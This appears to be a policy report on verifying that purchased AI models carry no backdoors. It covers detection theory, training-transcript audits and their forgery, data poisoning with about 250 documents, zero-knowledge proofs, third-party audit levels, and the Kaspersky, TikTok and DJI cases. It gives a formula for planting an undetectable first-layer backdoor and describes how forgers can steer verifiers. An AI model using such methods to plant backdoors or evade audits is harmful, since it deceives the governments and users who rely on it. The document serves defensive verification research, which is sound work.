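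The number of questions does not grow with the number of input variables, whereas the number of examples needed to train a new linear model does. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so with 100 input variables, the basic version needs a model whose errors on most inputs are 2,000 times smaller than the error the buyer will accept. A better version reduces this problem if the noise in the true answers is not malicious.

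The researchers proved similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can perform. The buyer doesn't have to trust the developer, but must know that the task has one of these simple forms. Nobody has shown that translating a document or writing software has such a form, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

The 2022 paper proposed a defence that relies on different assumptions. The buyer adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a very small malicious change. But an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer uses can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen target, so the average is also wrong.

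### Checking each input as it arrives

A ministry could also leave the backdoor in place and try to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
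3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and agrees with the clean model on all but a small fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. The VC dimension *d* measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible combination of yes and no. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the defender's chance of error is about one in 10,000, ignoring constants.

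The defender wins by training new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers. Such samples rarely include an input that the backdoor affects, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect model on the input being tested, the defender flags that input.

With limited computing, this method still works for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently. An even faster defence works for small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long branch, so the defender only needs to check how far down the tree an input travels. But Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the whole class of logic circuits of manageable size. Large neural networks can imitate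 such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can protect every possible network. Ordinary training may produce networks that are easier to defend, but these theorems don't establish whether it does.

The defences also assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. This assumption may fit a company that wants to sell loan approvals to whichever customers come along, but it doesn't fit a saboteur who wants a model to fail when it reads the name of a particular ministry. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 method works even when the attacker chooses the input, but only for tasks much simpler than those that governments give to language models.

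## Proofs and records of how a model was trained

The theorems on undetectable backdoors assume that the inspector examines the model only after training has finished. A regulator involved from the start could ask the developer to declare the data, code and random numbers it used, then check that they produce the weights of the model being sold. To pass, a developer who had secretly added poisoned examples would have to forge the record of a training run that never took place. How hard that is depends largely on how closely the regulator can reproduce the developer's calculations.

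### Repeating parts of a training run

A training transcript consists of the data in the order used, the settings and random seeds, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and check whether the result matches the later one. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will check it.

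Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe an audit for a client who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the settings and the base model, and the client publishes one hash that covers the whole data set.
2. After each training step, the company records a hash of the step's data and results, linked to the hash of the previous step. Every few steps it saves a checkpoint. This includes the weights, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator and the running averages that guide training, because a replay without them could take a different course.
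3. When training ends, the company seals the record with a hash that covers all the others, so it can't alter any step unnoticed.
4. A public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, then determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. The company hands over the checkpoints and data for those steps. The auditor repeats the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint and compares the results with the sealed hashes.

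The seal must come before the random draw. A company that knew which steps the auditor would check could do only those honestly.

Xia and colleagues tested a prototype on a model with 7 billion parameters, using random numbers from a local machine. They planted three deceptions in a 100-step training run and drew ten steps to check. The auditor accepted the first seven and stopped at the eighth, because the company had reported no change in the weights but the replay showed one. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

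If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5 per cent for one false step and 41 per cent for ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking more of the steps with unusual reported results. This cut the audit time by 49 and 67 per cent for two deceptions that left traces in the reports, but increased it by 38 per cent for one that did not. The company writes those reports, so it could also smooth them to keep the auditor away from a false step.

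### Forged transcripts

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for a company to show that it owned a model by showing that it had trained it. A verifier repeated some of the training steps the company had logged, favouring those that changed the weights most, and allowed for small differences between machines. The scheme was meant to stop anyone from forging a proof with less computing than the original training had used.

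Researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. A forger could add slight noise to training examples so that each update moved the weights in a chosen direction. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) criticised using one threshold for the permitted difference throughout training, because differences that arise without forgery are usually larger early on than later. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that forgers could also steer the verifier towards updates of their choice. For example, if the verifier always checks the largest updates, a forger can make sure those are genuine.

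Forgery is harder for a government to rule out than it is in an ownership dispute, because a developer backed by another state might spend more on forging the transcript than on training the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method designed for such opponents, called proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes every item of data and derives the random seed from those hashes. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes the whole order, so a forger can't adjust the data afterwards and keep the rest of the transcript.

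They also found a test for invented checkpoints. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this improvement then fades. The verifier can therefore sample a little of the data from each stretch of training and check that the improvement appears at the right checkpoint. With a 1 per cent sample, the new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training.

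The main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The tests exposed a transcript spliced together from two training runs, and another with checkpoints that were only averages of earlier and later ones. They also detected when the developer had skipped some of the declared data. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because the verifier can't test the model on text the verifier has never seen. Large additions changed the weights by a suspicious amount, and repeating that stretch of training confirmed the deception.

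Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data, including those that plant backdoors, and small direct edits to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers now train language models, because the data for it does not exist before training begins. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem.

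### Getting two machines to agree

An auditor who tolerates any rounding differences gives a forger room to hide a small change. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that needs no such tolerance. Rounding differences begin in the last digits of a number, so the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation. Two machines can still round nearly identical results differently, just as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in these borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

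The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. For a low error rate, proof-of-learning would need to compare weights within a tolerance at every step, which would take over 140 times as much storage as this method.

If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints from halfway through training, then from halfway through the half that contains the disagreement, and so on. In a run with a million checkpoints, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first checkpoint that differs. A court or a third government then has to repeat only the stretch of training just before that checkpoint.

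*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model with a billion parameters whose entire training anyone can check, step by step, on ordinary computers. The developers released all the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Making the training exactly reproducible meant that the main calculations ran several times slower than the standard method. The model trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model and scored lower. Xia and colleagues reported a smaller penalty, between 13 and 50 per cent, for their 7-billion-parameter model, but their auditor needed the same type of chip as the trainer.

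That requirement is a problem for a regulator that suspects the chip as well as the model. If a hidden circuit corrupted the arithmetic in every Nvidia GPU, a replay on another Nvidia GPU might reproduce the corruption and still match. Replaying the computation on an ordinary CPU from another maker would be a better check. According to Xia and colleagues, *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on a CPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a similar result for models that are already trained, obtained by imitating every rounding decision in software. The verifier needs to know the hardware, the software versions and how the system grouped users' requests. Full-scale training is harder to replay, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to use in training systems that developers have optimised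 for speed.

### Choosing the random seed together

Even a perfect replay starts from initial weights that the developer supplied. The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues takes advantage of this. The dishonest trainer first picks the secret key *z*, the list of +1s and −1s described earlier. For each row of the first layer it draws *n* ordinary random numbers, *g*, one for each input value, and in effect replaces them with

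*a* = *g* − ((*g*·*z* − *b*) ÷ *n*) *z*,

where *g*·*z* means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and *b* is a tiny random number. The new row satisfies *a*·*z* = *b*, which is what makes the key work. With 10,000 inputs, the adjustment typically moves each weight by only about a hundredth of its usual size. The trainer does everything else honestly, so an auditor who repeated every training step from these initial weights would get a perfect match.

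Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can draw them together. If the regulator supplied the first layer's numbers by itself, it could plant a backdoor of its own, so a suspicious developer would prefer a joint draw:

1. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and code.
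2. It picks a long random number and publishes only a hash of it.
3. The regulator publishes a random number of its own.
4. The developer reveals its number, and the regulator checks it against the hash.
5. Both sides combine the two numbers into a seed, and an agreed public program turns the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data.

The seed is unpredictable as long as one side picked its number at random, because neither side can adjust its number to the other's. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) states that commitments of this kind are necessary and sufficient for two parties to flip an unbiased public coin. A developer that disliked the seed could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed audit and not allow a second draw.

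This would defeat the 2026 backdoor. A key chosen in advance would fit a randomly drawn first layer roughly once in 2ⁿ attempts, and *n* might be 10,000. Training never changes the first layer in this construction, so the regulator could generate that layer from the seed and compare it with the delivered model without repeating the training. In an ordinary language model, training does change the first layer, so the regulator would have to replay the run to connect the seed to the finished weights.

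A joint seed has no effect on a backdoor that comes from the data or the code. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verification works best when the customer specifies the training method and buys only computing power, and is much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise. A government buying a model from OpenAI or DeepSeek faces the harder case, because the developer chose the data and wrote the code. The parties also have to draw the seed before training, so it is too late to do this for any model now on the market.

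### Finding 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed about the same as the training data grew from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would be harder with larger data sets. The trigger phrase in these tests only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler backdoor might need more documents.

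A regulator with the complete data could read a random sample. If it reads a fraction *f* of the documents, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰.

A 1 per cent sample would include one about 92 per cent of the time, but 1 per cent of a modern data set is a great deal of text. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per document.

| Training data | Documents | Chance that 10,000 random documents include a poisoned one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
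|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 6 million | 34% | 71,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 1% | 3.1 million |
| 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3) | 14.8 billion | 0.02% | 176 million |

The last row assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at a scale far beyond the experiments. At a minute per document, one person would need about 29 working years to read 3.1 million documents and more than 1,600 to read 176 million. Language models could read either sample, but they would also have to recognise the poison. If they recognised only one poisoned document in ten, the regulator would need an 11 per cent sample for the same 95 per cent chance. The number sequences that passed on a preference for owls show that harmful data can look innocuous.

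Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of where training data came from. A regulator could use these records to compare web pages with an independent archive and concentrate on the documents the developer wrote or changed. This comparison would miss a poisoned page that was also in the archive, and finding one would not show that the developer had put it there, since outsiders can also poison public text.

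A dishonest developer could also leave the 250 documents out of the declared data. At 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about half of one training batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which used 18,000 batches. If the backdoor still worked when all the documents were in one batch, a verifier who repeated a random 1 per cent of the run would have about a 1 per cent chance of detecting them.

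Repeating the whole training run would close this gap. Choi and colleagues rejected this as a general policy because a government checking every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. It may be affordable for one important model. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, though a slower, exactly repeatable version would cost more.

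An exact replay of the entire run from a joint seed would rule out undeclared data, rigged initial weights and later edits to the model, but not a backdoor taught by the declared data. Xia and colleagues exclude such backdoors from their audit because a company that trains on poisoned data it declared has followed the declared procedure. An honest developer and one who declared poisoned data would both pass the replay, so passing has a likelihood ratio of one for this kind of backdoor. The replay still helps because the regulator then knows that the data it is searching is the data used to train the model.

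### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the developer to show someone its data and weights. It could do so in a data centre that both sides trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls that "a tall order". With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would keep both secret. It would publish a hash of each, then prove that running a stated training program on the data produces the weights.

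Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain how such proofs work. The developer rewrites the program as a circuit *C* made only of additions and multiplications, with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Operations that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become entries in a table that the proof can look up. The developer then proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

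*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *x* and *y* are public. Here *w* would include the data and the weights, and *x* would include the hashes and the seed. The regulator can check the proof without learning *w*.

Such proofs are hard to produce because they take so much computing. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model on 16 inputs. At that speed, a single pass through a million images would take about two and a half years. Xia and colleagues cite newer systems that prove how a model was fine-tuned when the developer trains only a small set of added weights. Most research has focused on proving that a finished model gave a particular answer, which takes far less work than proving how it was trained. A developer could already produce narrower proofs, such as one showing that a frozen first layer came from the joint seed.

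A valid proof means that the regulator no longer has to trust the developer's account of the calculation, but it has to trust other things:

- **The proof system.** Its mathematics and software must be sound. Some systems also begin with a secret number that someone has to destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend choosing systems without such a secret where possible.
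- **The statement.** The circuit must include every condition that matters. When Xia and colleagues removed some of these conditions from an experimental checker of their own, which did not use zero-knowledge proofs, a cheat could swap the base model or train on undeclared data without detection.
- **The link to the real model.** The hash in the proof must belong to the model that the ministry uses. The ministry can check this itself if it has the weights. If it rents the model over the internet, it needs something like a signed report from the hardware.

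Keeping the training data secret also prevents the regulator from sampling it. The proof would be valid even if the data contained 250 hidden poisoned documents. The developer could prove further statements about the data, such as that no document contains a certain phrase, but the regulator would have to know which phrase to ask about.

### What employees know

People who worked on a model may know about a backdoor that no transcript reveals. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower programmes as evidence that doesn't depend on any chip or software. Interviewers could question engineers separately about who chose the data and who could change the weights after training, then compare the answers. Governments could set up both measures quickly. How well they work depends on how many people know about the backdoor, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

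Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect both measures to be effective. But they, like Baker and colleagues, are mainly concerned with large secret projects with many staff, whereas one engineer could add 250 documents. If each person who knew a secret had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it (an invented figure), a secret shared by 50 people would come out 92 per cent of the time, and one shared by three only 14 per cent. Sincere denials from the rest of the staff would be weak evidence, because they would not know about the secret.

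A foreign regulator has particular trouble relying on informants. An American engineer who gave a company's secrets to Beijing would risk prosecution, and a government that had ordered a backdoor could also order people not to disclose it. A rival firm or an intelligence service could also send a false informant.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments worldwide, shows how long such a secret can last. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold rigged machines through it. Former employees told journalists about the rigging in the 1990s, but the company denied it, and journalists did not publish the CIA's own account until 2020. Testimony about an AI model could be easier to confirm, because a regulator that has the weights can test a trigger the same day an informant names it.

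## Third-party audits, and how governments have received them

A developer can let outside auditors read its code, study its model's weights and question its staff. The auditors can then give a foreign regulator their conclusion without revealing the developer's secrets. But the regulator has to trust the auditors, who depend on what the developer lets them see. Kaspersky, TikTok and DJI all offered the American government some form of outside review, and it still restricted all three.

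### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how far anyone can rely on an audit of a leading AI developer. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. A backdoor planted by the developer does not fit neatly into any of these categories, but the two highest levels are meant to deal with a developer who lies.

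| Level | Access | Methods | Estimated cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Inputs and outputs of several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Weeks of the auditor's own tests; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models or training |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; staff in several departments | Months spent repeating some company tests and checking that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
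| AAL-3 (high) | Weights of all models; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety | Years of automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure; buildings and staff at short notice | Signed hardware reports; destructive tests of sample chips; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

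Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. Even the highest estimate is small compared with Nvidia's sales in China, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

At AAL-1, auditors largely trust the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely more on direct evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A regulator that fears deception can't accept that assumption.

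AAL-3 auditors have access to everything, but they can't personally watch every computer, so they rely on automated monitoring to learn which training runs took place and which models the company deployed. If the company has tampered with the monitoring, the auditors will analyse a false record. Several firms share the work, so the audit also depends on at least one of them being honest and competent enough to expose a problem that the others miss or hide. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

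The sample AAL-3 finding is that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed threshold. A developer could plant a backdoor in a much shorter run, and the finding would still be true. AAL-3 also assumes that the chips are sound, which the CAC doubted in the case of the H20.

AAL-4 drops most of these assumptions. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" because it is meant to work even against a well-funded cheat, such as when checking an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged it infeasible. It requires reliable hardware attestation and formally verified logging tools, and both still need research. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. In the meantime, they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

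AAL-1 audits have taken place. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage said his new organisation, which promotes such audits, planned pilot projects. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from a pilot at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

### Whom the auditor answers to

Most rules on auditors' independence are about money. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and that no client should provide too much of an audit firm's income. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 per cent. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

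American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, are about to hire auditors on a larger scale. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that they had agreed to do so by the end of the month. A month earlier, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had asked who would audit the auditors, though her own firm sells such audits. A Chinese regulator would also object that the companies will be hiring American auditors under an agreement with the White House.

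The auditor's nationality matters because governments can compel auditors as well as developers. If the US government had secretly ordered a backdoor, it might also be able to order an American auditor not to mention it. A clean report would then be about as likely with the backdoor as without it. A Chinese auditor would not have this problem, but an American developer would fear theft of its weights, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. If the law forbids access, though, even an honest company has to refuse, so its refusal is not evidence of guilt.

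Using auditors from several countries is safer than relying on one from a neutral country. Crypto AG was compromised even though it was Swiss. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being under improper pressure. The chance that all three are is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If all three are American and one secret order could silence them together, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent. An honest auditor also needs access to the relevant part of the system and the freedom to publish what it finds.

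An auditor who uses the developer's computers sees only what those computers display. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected computing on Nvidia H100s, but only for small models not in commercial use. A regulator that distrusted Nvidia would still have to rely on its chips in that trial.

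Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury shows that payment need not decide loyalty, since Huawei paid for it but its first duty was to GCHQ.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is an antivirus company based in Moscow. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned its products from federal networks, as Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services* recounts. Later that year the company announced a programme of outside review. It opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018, and later opened others, where governments could examine its source code, updates and rules for detecting viruses. Visitors could also rebuild the software and compare it with the released version. Kaspersky moved much of its data processing to Switzerland and hired an accounting firm to check how it protected its virus databases from tampering.

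The Commerce Department nevertheless banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity software in the United States in June 2024, after an investigation that began in 2021. The public text of its *Final Determination* (2024) bases the decision on what Russia could make the company do, and does not say that anyone had found a hidden function.

Kaspersky had proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American staff and operations. The department's detailed replies are in a confidential appendix. Kaspersky later said it had offered to let a trusted third party check its updates.

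Better evidence might have at least partly settled some of the department's objections. The department argued that engineers could design weaknesses into the source code, and that the collected data could identify individual users even though Kaspersky said it could not. An auditor with the code and a record of the data traffic could investigate both claims.

Other objections would have remained even after a perfect audit. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its leaders could change its data policies at will. It could also harm a customer without adding malicious code, by delaying the update that would let its software recognise a new virus. Inspecting the installed program would not reveal such a plan, and a missing update would look like an ordinary delay.

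The department exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and threat reports if they were purely informational. These services don't require software with deep access to a customer's machine, so the exemption was consistent with the stated concern.

### TikTok

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, made the most elaborate offer. In August 2022 it sent American officials a final draft of a security agreement. Under the draft, the American software company Oracle would store users' data and the app's source code in the United States, inspect the code, and review every change before it reached American users. Other outside firms would monitor and audit the arrangement. The government could approve key managers and, in certain circumstances, order the app stopped. TikTok called its version of the plan Project Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok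 collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024) described it as a $1.5 billion project.

The government rejected the draft in March 2023. David Newman, a senior official, explained why in a sworn declaration for the Justice Department (2024). ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok had 2 billion lines of source code, about 40 times as many as Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if it stayed the same, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

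TikTok disputed this, according to the federal appeals court's judgment in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (D.C. Cir. 2024). It said that Oracle could speed up the review with standard industry methods and pointed out that the agreement required a first review within 180 days. To meet that deadline, Oracle would have had to cover about 11 million lines a day, compared with 1.8 million under its own three-year estimate. Software can scan code that quickly for known kinds of flaws, but people can't read it that quickly. Language models have since made it feasible to read the whole code, which would be about 20 billion tokens at roughly ten tokens a line, though a model might not recognise a well-disguised backdoor.

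Newman also argued that reading every line of code would not be enough. TikTok's staff could use a feature called "heating" to show chosen videos to more people for ordinary commercial reasons, but Beijing could ask ByteDance to use it for propaganda without any change to the code. Outsiders watching the videos could not tell whether one appeared because it was popular, commercially useful or chosen by the Chinese government. Similarly, the proposed monitors could see that data was sent to China but not why.

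The remaining objection was to ByteDance itself. Newman said that Chinese law required companies to help the state and forbade them to disclose that help. He also said that the government makes such agreements only with companies in which it has a baseline of trust, and that ByteDance lacked that trust. This requirement limits what an audit can achieve, because the government must partly trust a company before it will rely on evidence of the company's good conduct. The requirement is still reasonable if auditors can see only part of what the company does.

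Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The government admitted to the appeals court that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what TikTok showed Americans. The court upheld the law anyway and deferred to the government's judgement on the value of Oracle's review. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed on 17 January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*.

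President Trump repeatedly delayed the TikTok ban. In January 2026 a new joint venture, mostly owned by American investors, took over the app's American business, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. Oracle remained responsible for security checks. The government accepted Oracle in much the same role once ByteDance no longer controlled the business, which suggests that ownership had mattered more than the quality of the code review.

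### DJI

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, commissioned several outside reviews to answer American fears that its products sent data to China. In 2018 the American firm Kivu Consulting bought DJI drones on the open market and reported that users could control whether the drones shared their data with DJI.

In 2020, the French security firm Synacktiv, which DJI had not hired, found that one of DJI's Android apps could download and install new software without going through Google's app store. DJI said the mechanism was meant to replace hacked versions of the app. Kivu had tested the products as they worked in 2018, so its report could not cover software that DJI might install later.

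The government's own favourable evidence had little effect either. In 2021 the press reported on a Pentagon analysis that had found no malicious code in two DJI drone models made for government use. The Pentagon then said the release was unauthorised and that DJI's products still posed a potential threat.

In December 2024 Congress told a national security agency to decide within a year whether equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to put the equipment on its list of security threats, according to the law firm Pillsbury. DroneLife (2025) reported that DJI asked the agencies to begin the review "immediately". DroneXL (2025) reported that DJI had written in March, June and December, and that no agency had started the review.

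The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) bases DJI's listing on an interagency group's decision dated 21 December, two days before the deadline. The decision covered all foreign-made drones and their critical components, as well as the equipment named in the 2024 law. The listing blocks FCC approval of new models. DroneXL concluded that DJI had been "banned by default", which is not the reason given in the official documents.

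A laboratory could test the group's warning that a drone might secretly send data abroad. Its warning that someone could disable drones through software updates is much harder to test, because the update may not exist yet. The group also argued that the United States needed its own drone industry in case of war. No audit could answer that objection, since even a drone proved harmless would still be foreign-made.

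The FCC allows exemptions for products that the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security specifically declares safe. In January 2026 it exempted drones on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list, as Mondaq (2026) reported. The Pentagon checks the cybersecurity of drones for this list and has approved some from European companies, so technical review can sometimes help a foreign maker. But the list also excludes drones with critical Chinese components, so DJI can't join it by passing a security test.

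### Orders and updates that come after the audit

A government with legal power over a company could order a backdoor before or after an audit, and the audit can only help detect one ordered before it. If Moscow might already have ordered a backdoor, the regulator should start out more suspicious, and a good audit can reduce that suspicion. But a clean report is equally likely whether or not Moscow will order a backdoor later, so it should not change the regulator's estimate of that risk.

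Suppose *c* is the regulator's confidence after an audit that a product is clean, and *q* is the chance each year that a later order and update will add a hidden function. If the yearly chances are independent, the regulator's confidence that the product is still clean after *t* years is

*c*(1 − *q*)ᵗ.

With *c* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.03 (both invented), confidence falls to 85 per cent after five years. A perfect audit, with *c* = 1, would raise that only to 86 per cent. Reducing *q* to 0.01 instead would raise it to 94 per cent. A regulator in this position would gain more from controlling updates than from paying for a better audit.

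A ministry can control changes to some products more than others. It can hold back new chip firmware, or keep its copy of a model's published weights unchanged. Antivirus software is much harder to control because it needs frequent updates to be useful. A developer that offers a model over the internet can change it at any time, even between two questions from the same user.

Brundage and colleagues say an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the model version and settings it covers and to lapse when these change significantly. This helps if the developer reports changes honestly or the regulator can detect them. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

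The US government's arguments against Russian and Chinese companies also apply to American ones. US law allows the government to demand data from communications companies and to forbid them from revealing the demand. China could accept every audit of Nvidia's current firmware as genuine and still object that the US government might order a different version next year.

### Cases in which a government said yes

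The United States makes security agreements with foreign-owned companies when it can check that they keep their promises. Newman gave the hypothetical example of a Chinese company investing in a business near a military base. The government could bar Chinese citizens from the site, have a trusted third party check identity documents at the gate, and inspect the entry logs and camera footage. Officials would not need to know the investor's intentions, because they could see whether anyone had broken the rule.

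China accepted a much more complex product when it bought a special edition of Windows. Microsoft had first let a Chinese government laboratory examine Windows source code in 2003, under a programme it also offered to Russia and NATO. But in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, China's central purchasing office excluded Windows 8 from new government computers.

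Microsoft then went beyond inspection by setting up a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that also makes military electronics. In 2016 it opened a centre in Beijing where officials could examine its code, and in 2017 it announced a version of Windows 10 made for the Chinese government. Agencies could use their own encryption, manage updates, and control the data Windows sent to Microsoft. Microsoft also removed features they did not need, such as its online storage service. The first customers included the national customs service and the city of Shanghai.

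China had been able to read Windows source code for more than a decade when it rejected Windows 8, so source review alone can't explain why it accepted Windows 10. The new control over updates and a state-owned partner probably mattered more. Both addressed the danger of later changes, which source review could not. China also had few practical alternatives because so much office software ran only on Windows.

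China's acceptance of Windows did not last. In December 2023 it issued purchasing guidelines that favoured domestic operating systems, and the Financial Times reported in March 2024 that government agencies would phase out Windows. China did not announce that it had found a backdoor. Wanting to build up a domestic industry may have been reason enough, as it may have been for the United States with drones.

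Tesla's cars are a more recent example. Chinese military sites and some government offices had kept them out for fear that their cameras would collect sensitive information. Tesla began storing its Chinese customers' data in China in 2021. On 28 April 2024, China's car industry association and its national computer emergency centre announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built cars and models from five Chinese manufacturers had met four data-security requirements. These included making faces outside the car unrecognisable and not collecting cabin data by default. Tesla said local authorities then lifted their restrictions.

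Chinese institutions had set the requirements and announced the results, so Beijing did not have to trust an American auditor. Politics may also have helped, since Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and its chief executive, Elon Musk, met China's premier in Beijing on the day of the announcement. The four requirements were also narrow enough to test. They covered only how the cars handled data, so a car that met them all could still have contained a remote shutdown function.

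## Inspection equipment that both sides can trust

A regulator that distrusts foreign auditors may want to use its own instruments, but a developer that fears theft will not want them near its weights or chip designs. If the developer supplies the instruments, the regulator has little reason to believe the readings. Nuclear arms control has had this problem for more than thirty years. When a country agrees to dismantle a warhead, foreign inspectors want to confirm that the sealed container holds a real one, but the host country can't let them see the warhead's design.

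### A red or green light

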